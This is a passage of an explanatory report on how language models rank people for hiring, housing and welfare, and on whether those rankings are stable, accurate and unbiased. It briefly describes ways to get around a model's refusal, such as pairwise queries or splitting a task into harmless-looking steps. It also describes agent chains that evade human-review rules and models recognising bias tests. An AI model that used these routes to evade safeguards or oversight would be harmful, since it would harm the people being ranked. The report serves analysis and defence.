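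Some outcomes involved saving N people from a particular country. The researchers fitted a utility curve, U = a ln N + b, for each country and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, saving one person in Japan had about the same utility as saving ten in the United States.

The underlying choices may have been less extreme than this ratio suggests. If two countries share the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. With a slope of 0.1, a difference of 0.23 in utility gives a ratio of about ten. A model whose utility rises slowly with the number of people saved will therefore appear to value nationalities very unequally, even if it only slightly prefers one to another.

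A forced choice also has no option for "equal", so a nearly indifferent model must choose on some other basis, perhaps the order of the answers. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the answers in both orders to reduce this problem. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that the cultural preferences models express can change a lot with the format of the question. The ten-to-one ratio is weak evidence of a settled belief about Americans, and it doesn't show how GPT-4o would treat an American's CV.

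The method matters more here than the ratio because anyone can use it to get around a refusal. If an agent refuses to rank 40 people by trustworthiness, a landlord can instead ask which of two applicants he should call first. A script could put each of the 780 possible pairs to the model in a separate conversation and combine the answers into a complete ranking without ever requesting one.

### A matched-pair test

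XSTest shows that models sometimes refuse a request because of a word in it, and the past-tense study shows that wording can also lead them to comply. If requests to rank people expose the same weakness, a model would refuse to produce a "trust score" but agree to produce a "risk tier" from the same data. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, though it would be fairly cheap to run.

A researcher could invent 200 cases, each with applicants, data about them and a stated consequence, such as which five get to view a flat. The researcher would give the model every case under several labels, such as "trust score", "culture fit" and "risk tier", in separate conversations. Each request would have to state the criteria and how the result will be used. Otherwise the model could reasonably interpret "culture fit" and "risk tier" differently, and different answers wouldn't be inconsistent.

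Suppose the model refuses 90 of the 200 cases when the label is "trust score" and 50 when it is "risk tier". It refuses 38 cases under both labels, 52 only as a trust score and 12 only as a risk tier. If the label made no difference, the 64 cases with different answers would split about 32 each way, with a standard deviation of 4. The count of 52 is five standard deviations above 32, which would very rarely happen by chance.

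Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the 64 differences would be random. Randomness should produce about equal numbers in each direction, so it can't explain a split of 52 to 12. Running each request several times would show how much of the variation comes from the label.

A model that refuses everything, or nothing, would pass this test easily. The researcher therefore also needs cases in which the label stays the same and the substance changes:

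| Data about the tenants | Labelled "risk tier" | Labelled "trust score" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| References from previous landlords | Help | Help |
| Holiday photos and private posts | Object | Object |

If a model responds to the substance, its answers stay the same across each row and differ down each column, and the pattern reverses if it responds to the label.

The graders should record more than whether the model refused. The model might rank the tenants but ignore the photos, or ask whether the tenants know about the score. With an agent, the graders should also check the files and emails it creates, since it could object to the label in its reply and still save a sorted list.

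## When models rank people, are the rankings stable, accurate and even-handed?

It depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Recent models rank clearly different people in much the same order every time, and usually pick the better qualified of two CVs. They are less reliable when applicants are closely matched. Changing only the name on a CV makes little difference in most recent tests, although some realistic prompts have produced large gaps between demographic groups. Hardly anyone has checked whether a language model's ranking predicts how well people do the job.

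### Do two runs give the same ranking?

Homelessness services in the United States have to decide which households get scarce housing first. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could rank the households, using real intake questionnaires from St. Louis. Because the records were confidential, the researchers used two small models that run on local computers, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They asked a model which of two households should get the more intensive help. They did this for about 40% of all possible pairs, combined the answers into a ranking, and repeated the procedure.

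| Households | Rank correlation between two Llama runs | Rank correlation between two DeepSeek runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Even if the two runs used different random samples of pairs, that can't explain such low figures, because each single adult took part in about 130 comparisons per run. If households' win rates had typically differed by 10 percentage points, the two rankings would have correlated at roughly 0.84. A correlation of 0.25 suggests that the real differences were only two or three points, so Llama was close to choosing at random.

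Inconsistency also limits accuracy. DeepSeek's rankings of young people agree so little between runs that a single ranking's correlation with true need must be below 0.2.

St. Louis already had two scoring tools, a vulnerability questionnaire and a medical frailty score. The models' rankings correlated only weakly with these scores, between −0.20 and 0.22. Pokharel and colleagues also tested how well each ranking predicted caseworkers' decisions. For single adults, the vulnerability questionnaire ranked someone who got intensive help above someone who didn't 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama and about 52% for DeepSeek. For families and young people, neither the tools nor the models did much better than the 50% expected by chance. Caseworkers can only offer housing that is available at the time, so no ranking by need could have predicted their decisions very well.

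Larger models gave steadier answers in a second experiment with ten pairs of households, but they didn't all agree. When given only forecasts of who would become homeless again, seven of eight models tended to give the better housing to the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 almost always gave it to the higher-risk one. A city that switched models could therefore change its policy without noticing. Both policies have defenders, since the first directs help to households likely to do well and the second to those in most danger.

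Newer models can be far more stable than the two small ones. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 34 models each rate 12 fictional students three times on how likeable and easy to get on with they seemed. On average, about 96% of the variation in a model's scores came from differences between the students, and 4% from chance or shifts between runs. The models also agreed on the order of the students, with an average rank correlation of 0.95. In a later study of six of these students, 198 people produced much the same order as the models, though the models' scores were more extreme at both ends.

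However, the researchers had designed the students to be easy to tell apart. Some were warm and considerate, while others were entitled, aggressive or contemptuous. The share of variation that reflects real differences is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the standard deviation of people's true scores and e is the standard deviation of the random error. If s was about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, a share of 96% means e was about 0.3. Among applicants whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the same error would reduce the share to about 50%.

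*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) had nine models rate ten sample answers to interview questions, such as how the candidate had handled a conflict. The share of variation in ratings that reflected real differences between answers ranged from 16% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 85% for GPT-5.4-pro. But all ten answers came from a popular online guide, so they were probably similar in quality, and 77% of the 4,600 ratings were "Leaning Hire". When answers differ so little, small random changes in the ratings have a large effect on this share. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro also ordered the answers differently, with a rank correlation of 0.25. But the ten answers were to different questions, so this is weak evidence about how either model would rank ten applicants.

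Employers often face the harder case, ranking similar people, because that is who tends to be left after an obvious first cut. Averaging several runs makes the rankings more stable. If single runs correlate at r, two averages of k runs each should correlate at kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.25, averaging five runs would raise the correlation to 0.63 and ten runs to 0.77, but reaching 0.9 would take 27 runs. Averaging reduces only random error, so a mistake the model makes in every run will remain.

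### The order of the candidates

Many models favour candidates in a particular position in the list. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India by adding qualifications to a basic CV or removing them, so they knew which of two CVs was stronger. All four models they tested picked the stronger CV more often when it was listed second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both picked the stronger CV less than half the time when it was listed first. In lists of four, the strongest CV did best when it was listed last.

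Other researchers found the opposite preference, for candidates listed first. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The first candidate in a list of four gained an average of 0.11 places, or one place in about one ranking out of nine. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), models that had to choose between two CVs overwhelmingly picked the first.

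An employer therefore can't correct for order by assuming that every model favours the same position. It can show the model each pair in both orders and record a tie if the answers differ, but with 40 applicants that takes 1,560 comparisons.

Scoring each CV separately takes 40 requests and avoids the problem of order, but a score of 60 out of 100 isn't equivalent across models. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions, and found it was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer that kept a cut-off of 60 while changing models could end up with a very different shortlist.

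The wording of a CV can also affect a model's decision. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) rewrote CVs without changing the applicant's competence and counted how often a model's decision changed. Models that were better at recognising the stronger applicant weren't necessarily less sensitive to the rewriting.

### Can models recognise the better-qualified applicant?

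The best recent models can usually pick the stronger of two applicants when one has everything the other has and something more. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of CVs based on 186 real job descriptions. A model wrote a CV that met exactly the stated requirements. The researchers then made weaker versions that lacked one, two or three of the required qualifications, and stronger versions that added qualifications the employer preferred. Nine models were asked to pick the better CV in each pair or abstain. The ranges below cover two sets of CVs, written by different models.

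| Model | Correct when CVs differed by one qualification | Correct when CVs differed by three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most of the errors were abstentions. In the median model, only 7% of the errors were choices of the weaker CV. Abstaining is fairly harmless if a person then looks at both CVs, but many hiring systems don't allow abstentions. On real CVs from an online forum, the models were correct 9 percentage points less often on average.

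Developers have since released stronger models than these, and the newest would probably score higher, though a recent release date doesn't guarantee it. When Roy and colleagues asked models to check CVs against a list of requirements, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the missing qualifications and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted the weakened CV every time they asked for a yes or no. Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did.

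Both experiments are easier than real hiring in one respect, because real applicants usually have different strengths. For example, one may have more experience while another knows the right software. There is no correct way to rank them unless someone decides how much each strength matters in the job.

### Do the rankings predict job performance?

There is very little evidence on whether models' rankings predict how well people work. Researchers more often compare models with recruiters, whose decisions can themselves be poor and biased, as Castleman and colleagues point out. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, used data on 4,372 people who had taken both an AI interview and a final interview with a person. It measured who passed and who reported a new job five months later, but not how well they worked.

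A field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel comes closer. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, they randomly assigned applicants at one firm to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. The main comparison covered 53,660 applications. The AI interviewer led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. Among hires with performance records, the researchers found no meaningful difference in performance. But human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire, so the experiment supports using AI to conduct interviews but didn't test how well it ranks applicants.

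The most detailed outcome data come from models that aren't language models. Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, studied a Mexican hiring platform that gives applicants for jobs such as warehouse work a 42-question personality test. The data included 8,119 people whom three large employers had hired before using the test for screening. For each employer, the researchers trained a model to predict which workers would still be there after 90 days. Given one worker who stayed and one who left, both from its own employer, each model ranked the one who stayed higher at least 85% of the time. At the other two employers, it did no better than chance.

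An accuracy of 85% is surprisingly high. If half of the workers stay, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, whereas conscientiousness tests typically correlate with job performance at 0.19. Alidaee and colleagues attribute the models' failure at other firms to differences in what employers need. For example, better emotional control raised predicted retention at two firms and lowered it at the third, at least for people with middling scores. Each model could also have learned peculiarities of its own firm's records, so someone should repeat the study with workers hired later.

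If the explanation about employers' needs is right, a general-purpose model without outcome data from a particular workplace would have to guess whether a trait helps or hurts there.

Studies of models that score recorded interviews are also scarce; *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* describes a "dearth of published empirical research" on them. No published study seems to have measured how well people did the job after a general-purpose language model ranked their CVs, so nobody can yet compare such a ranking with the 0.42 for structured interviews.

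### Does changing the name change the result?

To test for bias, researchers often send a model two CVs that differ only in the name. An influential early example is Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 study of CV screening by retrieval, in which a model converts each text into a list of numbers and looks for the CVs whose lists are closest to the job description's. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports that the study found many of the gender and race disparities already known from older hiring algorithms.

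More recent chat models tend to show smaller gaps, or gaps in the opposite direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models by asking whether to invite fictional applicants to a phone screening, using about 6,000 real American job adverts. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, favoured white names and, in a second test, men. None of the later models significantly favoured white names or men, and most of them significantly favoured Black names and women.

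The published figures make it possible to calculate approximate impact ratios, which compare the lower selection rate with the higher one:

| Model (release year) | Selection rates | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | White names 92.1%, Black names 89.9% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Black names 43.5%, white names 40.5% | 0.93 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | Women 27.9%, men 22.1% | 0.79 |
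| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | Black names 78.1%, white names 77.9% | 1.00 |

Only Claude 3 Haiku's ratio falls below the four-fifths threshold, and it disadvantages men. Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.1 percentage points is larger than the 1.6 points found in a field experiment with large American employers. That comparison is misleading because GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted nearly everyone, so the gap is small relative to its acceptance rates. In another field experiment, from 2004, white names got 50% more replies from employers than Black names. The gap was only about 3.2 points, but the impact ratio was 0.67 because replies were rare.

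Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear bias in five newer models, which they sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups was significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. For yes-or-no shortlisting, the models' rates for Black and white names were within 0.2 points of each other, an impact ratio of nearly 1.00. In rankings of four job applicants, further tests ruled out an average penalty of more than about 0.05 places. The tests on lending and triage were less precise and couldn't exclude penalties of 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage.

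In India, Roy and colleagues found no overall difference in scores between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes or tribes and other surnames. But individual scores could differ sharply. For one version of a surgeon's CV, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave "Rahul Damor" 30 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, and they also found large differences in the opposite direction, so it is better evidence of instability than of bias.

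### Bias that appears with realistic prompts

Laboratory prompts leave out much of the context an employer would include. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no bias when they used simple prompts that warned the models against discrimination. When they added a company's name, location and description of its culture from its careers page, Mistral Small's gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. All these gaps favoured Black applicants, and gaps by sex favoured women.

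The study's main figures are gaps between groups rather than selection rates. But an 11-point gap passes the four-fifths rule only if the favoured group's interview rate is at least 55%, and few employers interview that large a share of applicants.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap came back when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. It also remained after they deleted the diversity language taken from careers pages, so that language doesn't seem to be the cause. A reader could not have caught the bias from the models' explanations. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, its reasoning never mentioned either.

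Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's internal calculations. They compared its average activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for the two groups and treated the difference as a direction u that represents race or sex. They then replaced each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, where b is the midpoint between the groups along u, so that every applicant has the same position in that direction. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, usually with little loss of general ability. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

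### Models prefer their own writing

Models can also favour text they wrote themselves, a bias that name tests don't detect. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each CV, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one. After statistical adjustment for writing quality, the larger models had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own version about 91 times in 100. Some models preferred their own summary even where human judges thought the original was better.

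GPT-4o tended to choose summaries by DeepSeek-V3 over its own, so part of the "self-preference" effect could be a general preference for AI writing, and the name may not be quite right.

In simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries. If these figures are treated as relative selection rates, the impact ratio for people who write their own summaries is between 0.81 and 0.63. These people aren't a protected group, but the effect could become a legal problem if, for example, older applicants use AI less. The models in the pairwise tests saw only the summaries, so the preference might be weaker when a model reads whole CVs.

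Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text reduced the self-preference from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3. Xu and colleagues also let two very small models vote alongside the large one, which reduced GPT-4o's figure to 30%. Two coin tosses in place of the small models would have achieved most of that reduction, from 82% to 41%, because they would outvote GPT-4o a quarter of the time. They would also outvote it when it was right about who was better qualified.

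### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how the question is asked, especially whether it allows ties. In *Beyond the Name*, when models had to choose between an Anglo name and another name, the apparent impact ratio was 0.39, which would be severe adverse impact. The disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie, and seven of the nine tied at least 94% of the pairs. Castleman and colleagues also forced models to choose between equally qualified applicants. The models picked white men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference.

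Forced choices also occur outside the laboratory. An employer with five interview slots has to break ties, and a model that favours one group whenever qualifications are equal will affect who gets interviewed. Drawing lots among tied applicants would avoid this bias.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the requests they had received earlier and asked what the requests were for. When four CVs had been identical except for the names, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the CVs also differed in quality, they did so only 2% of the time. The models gave every identical set a tie, but they also gave ties when the CVs differed only in a hobby, so the ties may be a sensible answer to identical CVs rather than a reaction to being tested.

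The effects of newer models and simpler prompts are harder to separate, because Vohra and Ravikiran used 2026 models with minimal instructions, while Karvonen and Marks used models from 2025 and earlier with detailed company information. The newer models may be more even-handed, or they might show the same bias when given a realistic prompt. Nobody seems to have published results from running the realistic prompts on late-2026 models.

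Some apparent bias comes from a flaw in the comparison. In one part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran found a difference of 0.32 points on a five-point scale between Black and white names. The two groups had accidentally received different CVs, and the difference shrank to 0.01 when the comparison used the same applications for both.

### Treating a model's ranking as a selection procedure

An employer that uses a model to rank applicants should treat the whole set-up as its selection procedure, including the model version, the instructions, the company description in the prompt, the answer format, the order of the CVs and the number of runs. Changing any of these can change who gets an interview. A vendor's statement that the model passed a bias test is of little use if the test used a different prompt.

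The employer can test much of this before it rejects anyone. It can take old CVs for the same job, remove a required qualification and check that the score falls. It can also swap the names, reverse the order, have the model rewrite the summary, and run everything several times. If these last changes or repeat runs move applicants by ten places in a list of 40, the employer shouldn't use the list to choose between sixth and seventh place. Scoring each CV separately against approved criteria, with ties allowed, avoids several of the faults these studies found.

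The employer still needs selection rates for real applicants, because name-swap tests miss the effects of neutral criteria. A model may also reliably detect a missing qualification that makes no difference to the work. Only a job analysis or data on later performance can show whether the qualification matters.

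## How could an agent tell an acceptable request from a prohibited one?

An agent could find out what decision a ranking is for, then check whether the criteria, data and consequences fit that decision. The six questions proposed below for doing this combine American selection law with the European ban on social scoring. No court or regulator has adopted them, so a request that passes could still be illegal somewhere.

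### Six questions

1. What decision will the score serve?
2. Is each criterion tied to that decision?
3. Where did each piece of data arise?
4. What happens to the people at the bottom of the list, and is it proportionate?
5. Can those people learn of the score and object to it?
6. Has anyone checked whether the score is valid and how it affects different groups?

An agent can answer only some of these questions from the request. It has to ask the deployer (the employer, landlord or office using it) about others, and it has to accept some answers it can't verify.

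| Subject | What the agent can see | What it can ask | What only the deployer knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | A stated purpose, such as a job description | What the list is for | Whether the list will later serve another purpose |
| Criteria | Those in the request, and any it adds itself | Why a criterion matters | What the work is like in practice |
| Data | The files and web pages themselves | Who supplied them, and for what | Whether it collected them lawfully |
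| Consequences | Instructions such as "email the rest" | What people with low scores lose | What it really does with them |
| Objections | A notice to applicants, if the files include one | Whether people know about the score | Whether anyone reads their objections |
| Evidence | Usually nothing | Whether a validity study or bias audit exists | How the people it selected performed, and each group's selection rate |

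An agent first needs to know what decision the ranking is for, because whether a criterion is relevant depends on that decision. Punctuality, for example, matters when hiring a bus driver but hardly at all when choosing a tenant.

The agent's most reliable information is about the data. A landlord can misdescribe his purpose, but the agent can see for itself that a file is a holiday photo. It knows least about whether the ranking is valid and how it affects different groups. It can still rank 40 CVs once for a recruiter who will read them, but it shouldn't start rejecting 10,000 applicants a year on its own without evidence on both points.

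### Four responses

- Do the task, and state any assumption about its purpose.
- Do it with changes, by leaving out some criteria or by listing who meets a pass mark instead of ranking everyone.
- Ask first.
- Decline, explain which part is the problem, and offer an acceptable alternative.

An agent should ask only if the answer could change what it does. When a recruiter sends CVs with a job description, asking about the purpose wastes time. A request to score people for "reliability" could have a harmless or harmful purpose, so it is worth asking about. Declining makes sense if no plausible answer would make the task acceptable, or if the user insists on the objectionable part.

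If the agent leaves something out of the ranking, it has to say so. Otherwise a recruiter who supplied social media posts will believe the ranking reflects them.

A pass mark suits cases where the evidence can show whether people meet a minimum standard but not how they rank against each other. Roy and colleagues found that a model's overall yes or no can hide missing qualifications, so the agent should report separately whether a person meets each requirement.

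### Six requests

A recruiter asks an agent to rank 40 CVs against a job description for a payroll clerk. The agent should do it, because the purpose is clear, the applicants sent their CVs for it, and nothing suggests that the recruiter will use the list without reviewing it. The agent can compare each CV with the requirements, report closely matched applicants as ties and mention that nobody has validated the ranking. If the description demands a degree, the agent can point out that the listed duties don't seem to need one. It should leave the decision to reject anyone to the recruiter.

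The recruiter then adds links to the applicants' social media accounts. The agent should rank the CVs and leave out the accounts, because the posts come from private life and have no apparent connection to payroll work. Even if the posts predicted performance, using them might still be unfair. But if the job were running a museum's social media, and applicants had submitted accounts they ran for earlier employers, the agent should assess those posts because they are work samples.

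A company has to cut ten of 60 jobs, and a manager asks the agent to rank the staff for redundancy from a year of chat logs. The agent should decline to use the logs, even though they come from work, because the request names no criterion and the consequence is severe. Counting messages would reward people who type a lot, and judging their tone would reward people who agree with the manager. Someone who spent four months on parental leave would have sent about a third fewer messages, so the ranking could also disadvantage women. The agent can offer to compare staff on the skills that the remaining jobs require, using training records and appraisals that the staff can check.

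Suppose a landlord asks an agent to score prospective tenants for "reliability". He could mean that they pay rent on time or that they never complain about the boiler, so the agent should ask which he means. If he means paying rent, the agent can check proof of income and references against a fixed requirement and list everyone who meets it. The landlord can then choose among them after a viewing or draw lots. If he means not complaining, the agent should decline, since tenants are entitled to ask for repairs.

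Suppose an online shop gives an agent the purchases and past payment disputes of 10,000 customers and asks it to rank them by risk of payment fraud, so that staff can check the top 100. The agent should do this. If 50 of the customers are fraudulent and 40 of them are in the top 100, the check will also affect 60 innocent people, but it will only delay their parcels by a day. Automatically closing all 100 accounts would be much harder to justify.

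Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction for insurance. Where the law permits, an insurer may pay a claim on a model's recommendation without human review, but a person must review any refusal. This works because paying one claim takes nothing from anyone else, whereas approving one of 12 applicants for a flat means rejecting the other 11.

The answer about the shop also reverses if the shop wants to sell the fraud ranking to letting agents. The data and the calculation are the same, but the 60 innocent customers could now lose a flat over a disputed payment for shoes, so the AI agent should decline.

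A city asks for a trustworthiness score for every resident, based on library records, tax payments and rubbish collection. The agent should decline this too. The city hasn't said what decision the score is for, so it could use it for anything. The request also closely resembles one of the European Commission's examples of prohibited scoring. Even if the city announced the scheme, an overdue library book would still be irrelevant to someone's benefits. If the city only wants to remind people about unpaid tax, the agent can list the overdue accounts without scoring anyone.

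### Web searches, memory and split tasks

An agent can also turn an acceptable request into a prohibited one without being told to. Suppose it searches for each applicant's name to confirm their work history. For one applicant, it finds a former employer's staff page, but also a photo from a protest and a fundraising page for cancer treatment. The recruiter didn't ask for the photo or the fundraising page, but the agent has brought that data from other contexts into hiring, and the employer is responsible for the consequences.

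Telling the agent to ignore what it found is a weak safeguard, because a model's explanation may leave out what influenced its decision. Limiting the search beforehand is safer. The employer can let the agent consult a register of professional licences and block general searches for names. It can also have one agent check facts and another rank people, so that the ranking agent receives only "licence confirmed". The employer could check whether these limits held by reviewing a log of the pages opened.

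An agent with memory can turn single ratings into a record over time. A manager might ask every Friday which staff were slow to reply that week. Each rating uses only a few days of data, but an agent that saves its answers has 52 ratings per person after a year, which it could use when the manager asks whom to promote. The European ban covers evaluations based on data from a period of time, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) call for considering all the circumstances so that nobody can circumvent this condition. A file of 52 weekly ratings would probably meet it. To avoid building such a file, the agent could store each rating with its purpose and an expiry date, and refuse to reuse it for a different decision.

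An agent without memory has the opposite weakness, because a user can split a task into harmless-looking steps. On Monday a landlord asks for some people's public posts, and on Tuesday for a summary of each person's habits. On Wednesday he asks the agent to score each summary from 1 to 5 for tidiness, and on Thursday to sort a spreadsheet by column F. Without the earlier requests, the agent can't tell that column F ranks tenants by their private lives.

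A coordinating agent may divide a job among several others and give each one only the information it needs, so the job's purpose isn't passed on, even if nobody meant to hide it.

Splitting a task among agents can also weaken rules on human review. Anthropic exempts internal summaries, fixed rules, and carrying out a decision that a person has already made. One agent could summarise 40 applicants, a second could drop everyone whose summary lacks the word "leadership", and a third could email the rejections after a manager clicks "approve". An employer might claim an exemption for each step, but together the agents have screened and rejected candidates, which the policy treats as high-risk.

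A coordinating agent should pass on the task's purpose with every subtask. An agent should check most thoroughly just before a step that affects someone, such as sending rejections, because only then can it consider the criteria, the data and the consequence together. This check requires a log of the whole task, but the log doesn't need to become a permanent file on each applicant.

### Scoring that nobody ordered

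Several agents could together produce something like social scoring without anyone asking for it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which this happens in a welfare system. The scenario draws on SyRI, the Dutch fraud detection system.

In the scenario, people apply for benefits through their own agents, and a welfare agency's agent checks the applications and labels one applicant "high risk". Agents at other agencies, such as the tax office, receive the label without the data behind it or its error rate, and treat it as a fact about the person. These agents use similar data and methods, so they tend to reach the same conclusion, and each treats the others' agreement as confirmation.

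The applicant now faces more inspections and more requests for documents. Inspectors who look more closely find more minor violations, which seem to justify the label. Some people stop applying to avoid the trouble, and the system may count this as a fall in need.

The false confirmation can seriously mislead a caseworker. Suppose 5% of applicants commit fraud, and an agent flags 80% of them and 10% of honest applicants. About 30% of the people it flags are then fraudulent. If a second agent with the same error rates independently flags one of these people, the probability of fraud rises to 77%. If the second agent has only copied the first, the caseworker still sees two warnings, but the probability stays at about 30%.

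Nobody has observed this whole chain of events. Its final stages are speculative: citizens lose trust in the state and democracy erodes. The early steps are more plausible. According to Darius and colleagues, SyRI's risk reports could already reach other agencies, which typically saw the result but not how the system had produced it.

The six questions are less useful here, because every agency has a legitimate decision to make and no single request looks wrong. Darius and colleagues leave prevention to later research, but some precautions seem sensible. An agency could reject any label that arrives without its source, date and purpose, and refuse to count a forwarded label as independent evidence. It could also keep a list of everyone it sent a label to, so that it can notify them if the label is corrected and they don't keep treating the person as "high risk".

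### Do human reviewers correct a biased ranking?

Several of the responses above rely on a person to review the agent's work. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether reviewers catch bias, which seems to depend on how they do the review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to choose three of five applicants for interview. Two white applicants and two from another racial group were about equally qualified, and the fifth applicant was clearly unqualified. Participants showed no significant preference by race without AI advice, and then saw recommendations from a simulated AI. For well-paid jobs, they chose mostly white applicants 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white applicants, and 9% of the time when it recommended only applicants from the other group. When the AI was moderately biased,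 their choices closely matched its bias.

Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor changed their choices considerably in some conditions. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop don't solve this problem.

However, the set-up made the AI's recommendations easy to accept. Participants had to pick three of four equally good applicants, so one group always had a majority. Anyone who accepted the two applicants the AI recommended and added a third would have reproduced its bias without choosing a worse applicant. The experiment is good evidence that recommendations decide close cases, which are common near the cut-off of a shortlist, but weaker evidence that reviewers would accept someone plainly unsuitable.

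Professionals were much less obedient in an experiment that Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They asked 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored sex and nationality, and others had advice from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants who had an AI which kind it was.

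Participants chose the applicant the AI preferred only about 55% of the time, even when its grades clearly differed, and they followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Participants working alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the discriminatory one. So reviewers can absorb some of an AI's bias even when they ignore most of its advice.

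The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruitment. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters contact suitable people from a database of CVs. The recruiters could first look through an AI's recommendations or skip them and search for themselves. The impact ratios compare the rates at which women and men in the database ended up in each group:

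| Group of candidates | Women's impact ratio |
| --- | --- |
| The AI's top recommendations | 0.71 |
| People recruiters contacted from the recommendations | 0.79 |
| People they contacted after then searching for themselves | 0.88 |
| Everyone they contacted for these vacancies | 0.85 |
| People they contacted when they skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |

The first four rows cover the same 37,070 vacancies, so the rise from 0.71 to 0.79 is fairly good evidence that review corrected part of the gap. The difference between 0.85 and 0.81 is harder to interpret, because recruiters decided for themselves which vacancies to use the AI for. The ratios also don't account for who was qualified for each job.

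The Danish recruiters may have done better than Wilson's participants because of their working conditions. They viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy, could look beyond the AI's list, and didn't see names or photos. An employer could copy these conditions by hiding names and having reviewers search among the people the agent ranked low.

Judges also vary in how they use algorithmic advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research, reports that judges in one trial followed the recommendations 70% of the time, while other studies found that people often overrode them. Some judges outperformed the algorithm, so overriding it isn't always a mistake.

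A better AI may make human review worse. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI, apparently because a good one made them less attentive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't hurt the careers of reviewers who have speed targets. An employer could also test reviewers by planting a few wrong rankings in the queue. A reviewer who catches half of all such errors would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time, so one who misses all five probably isn't checking much.

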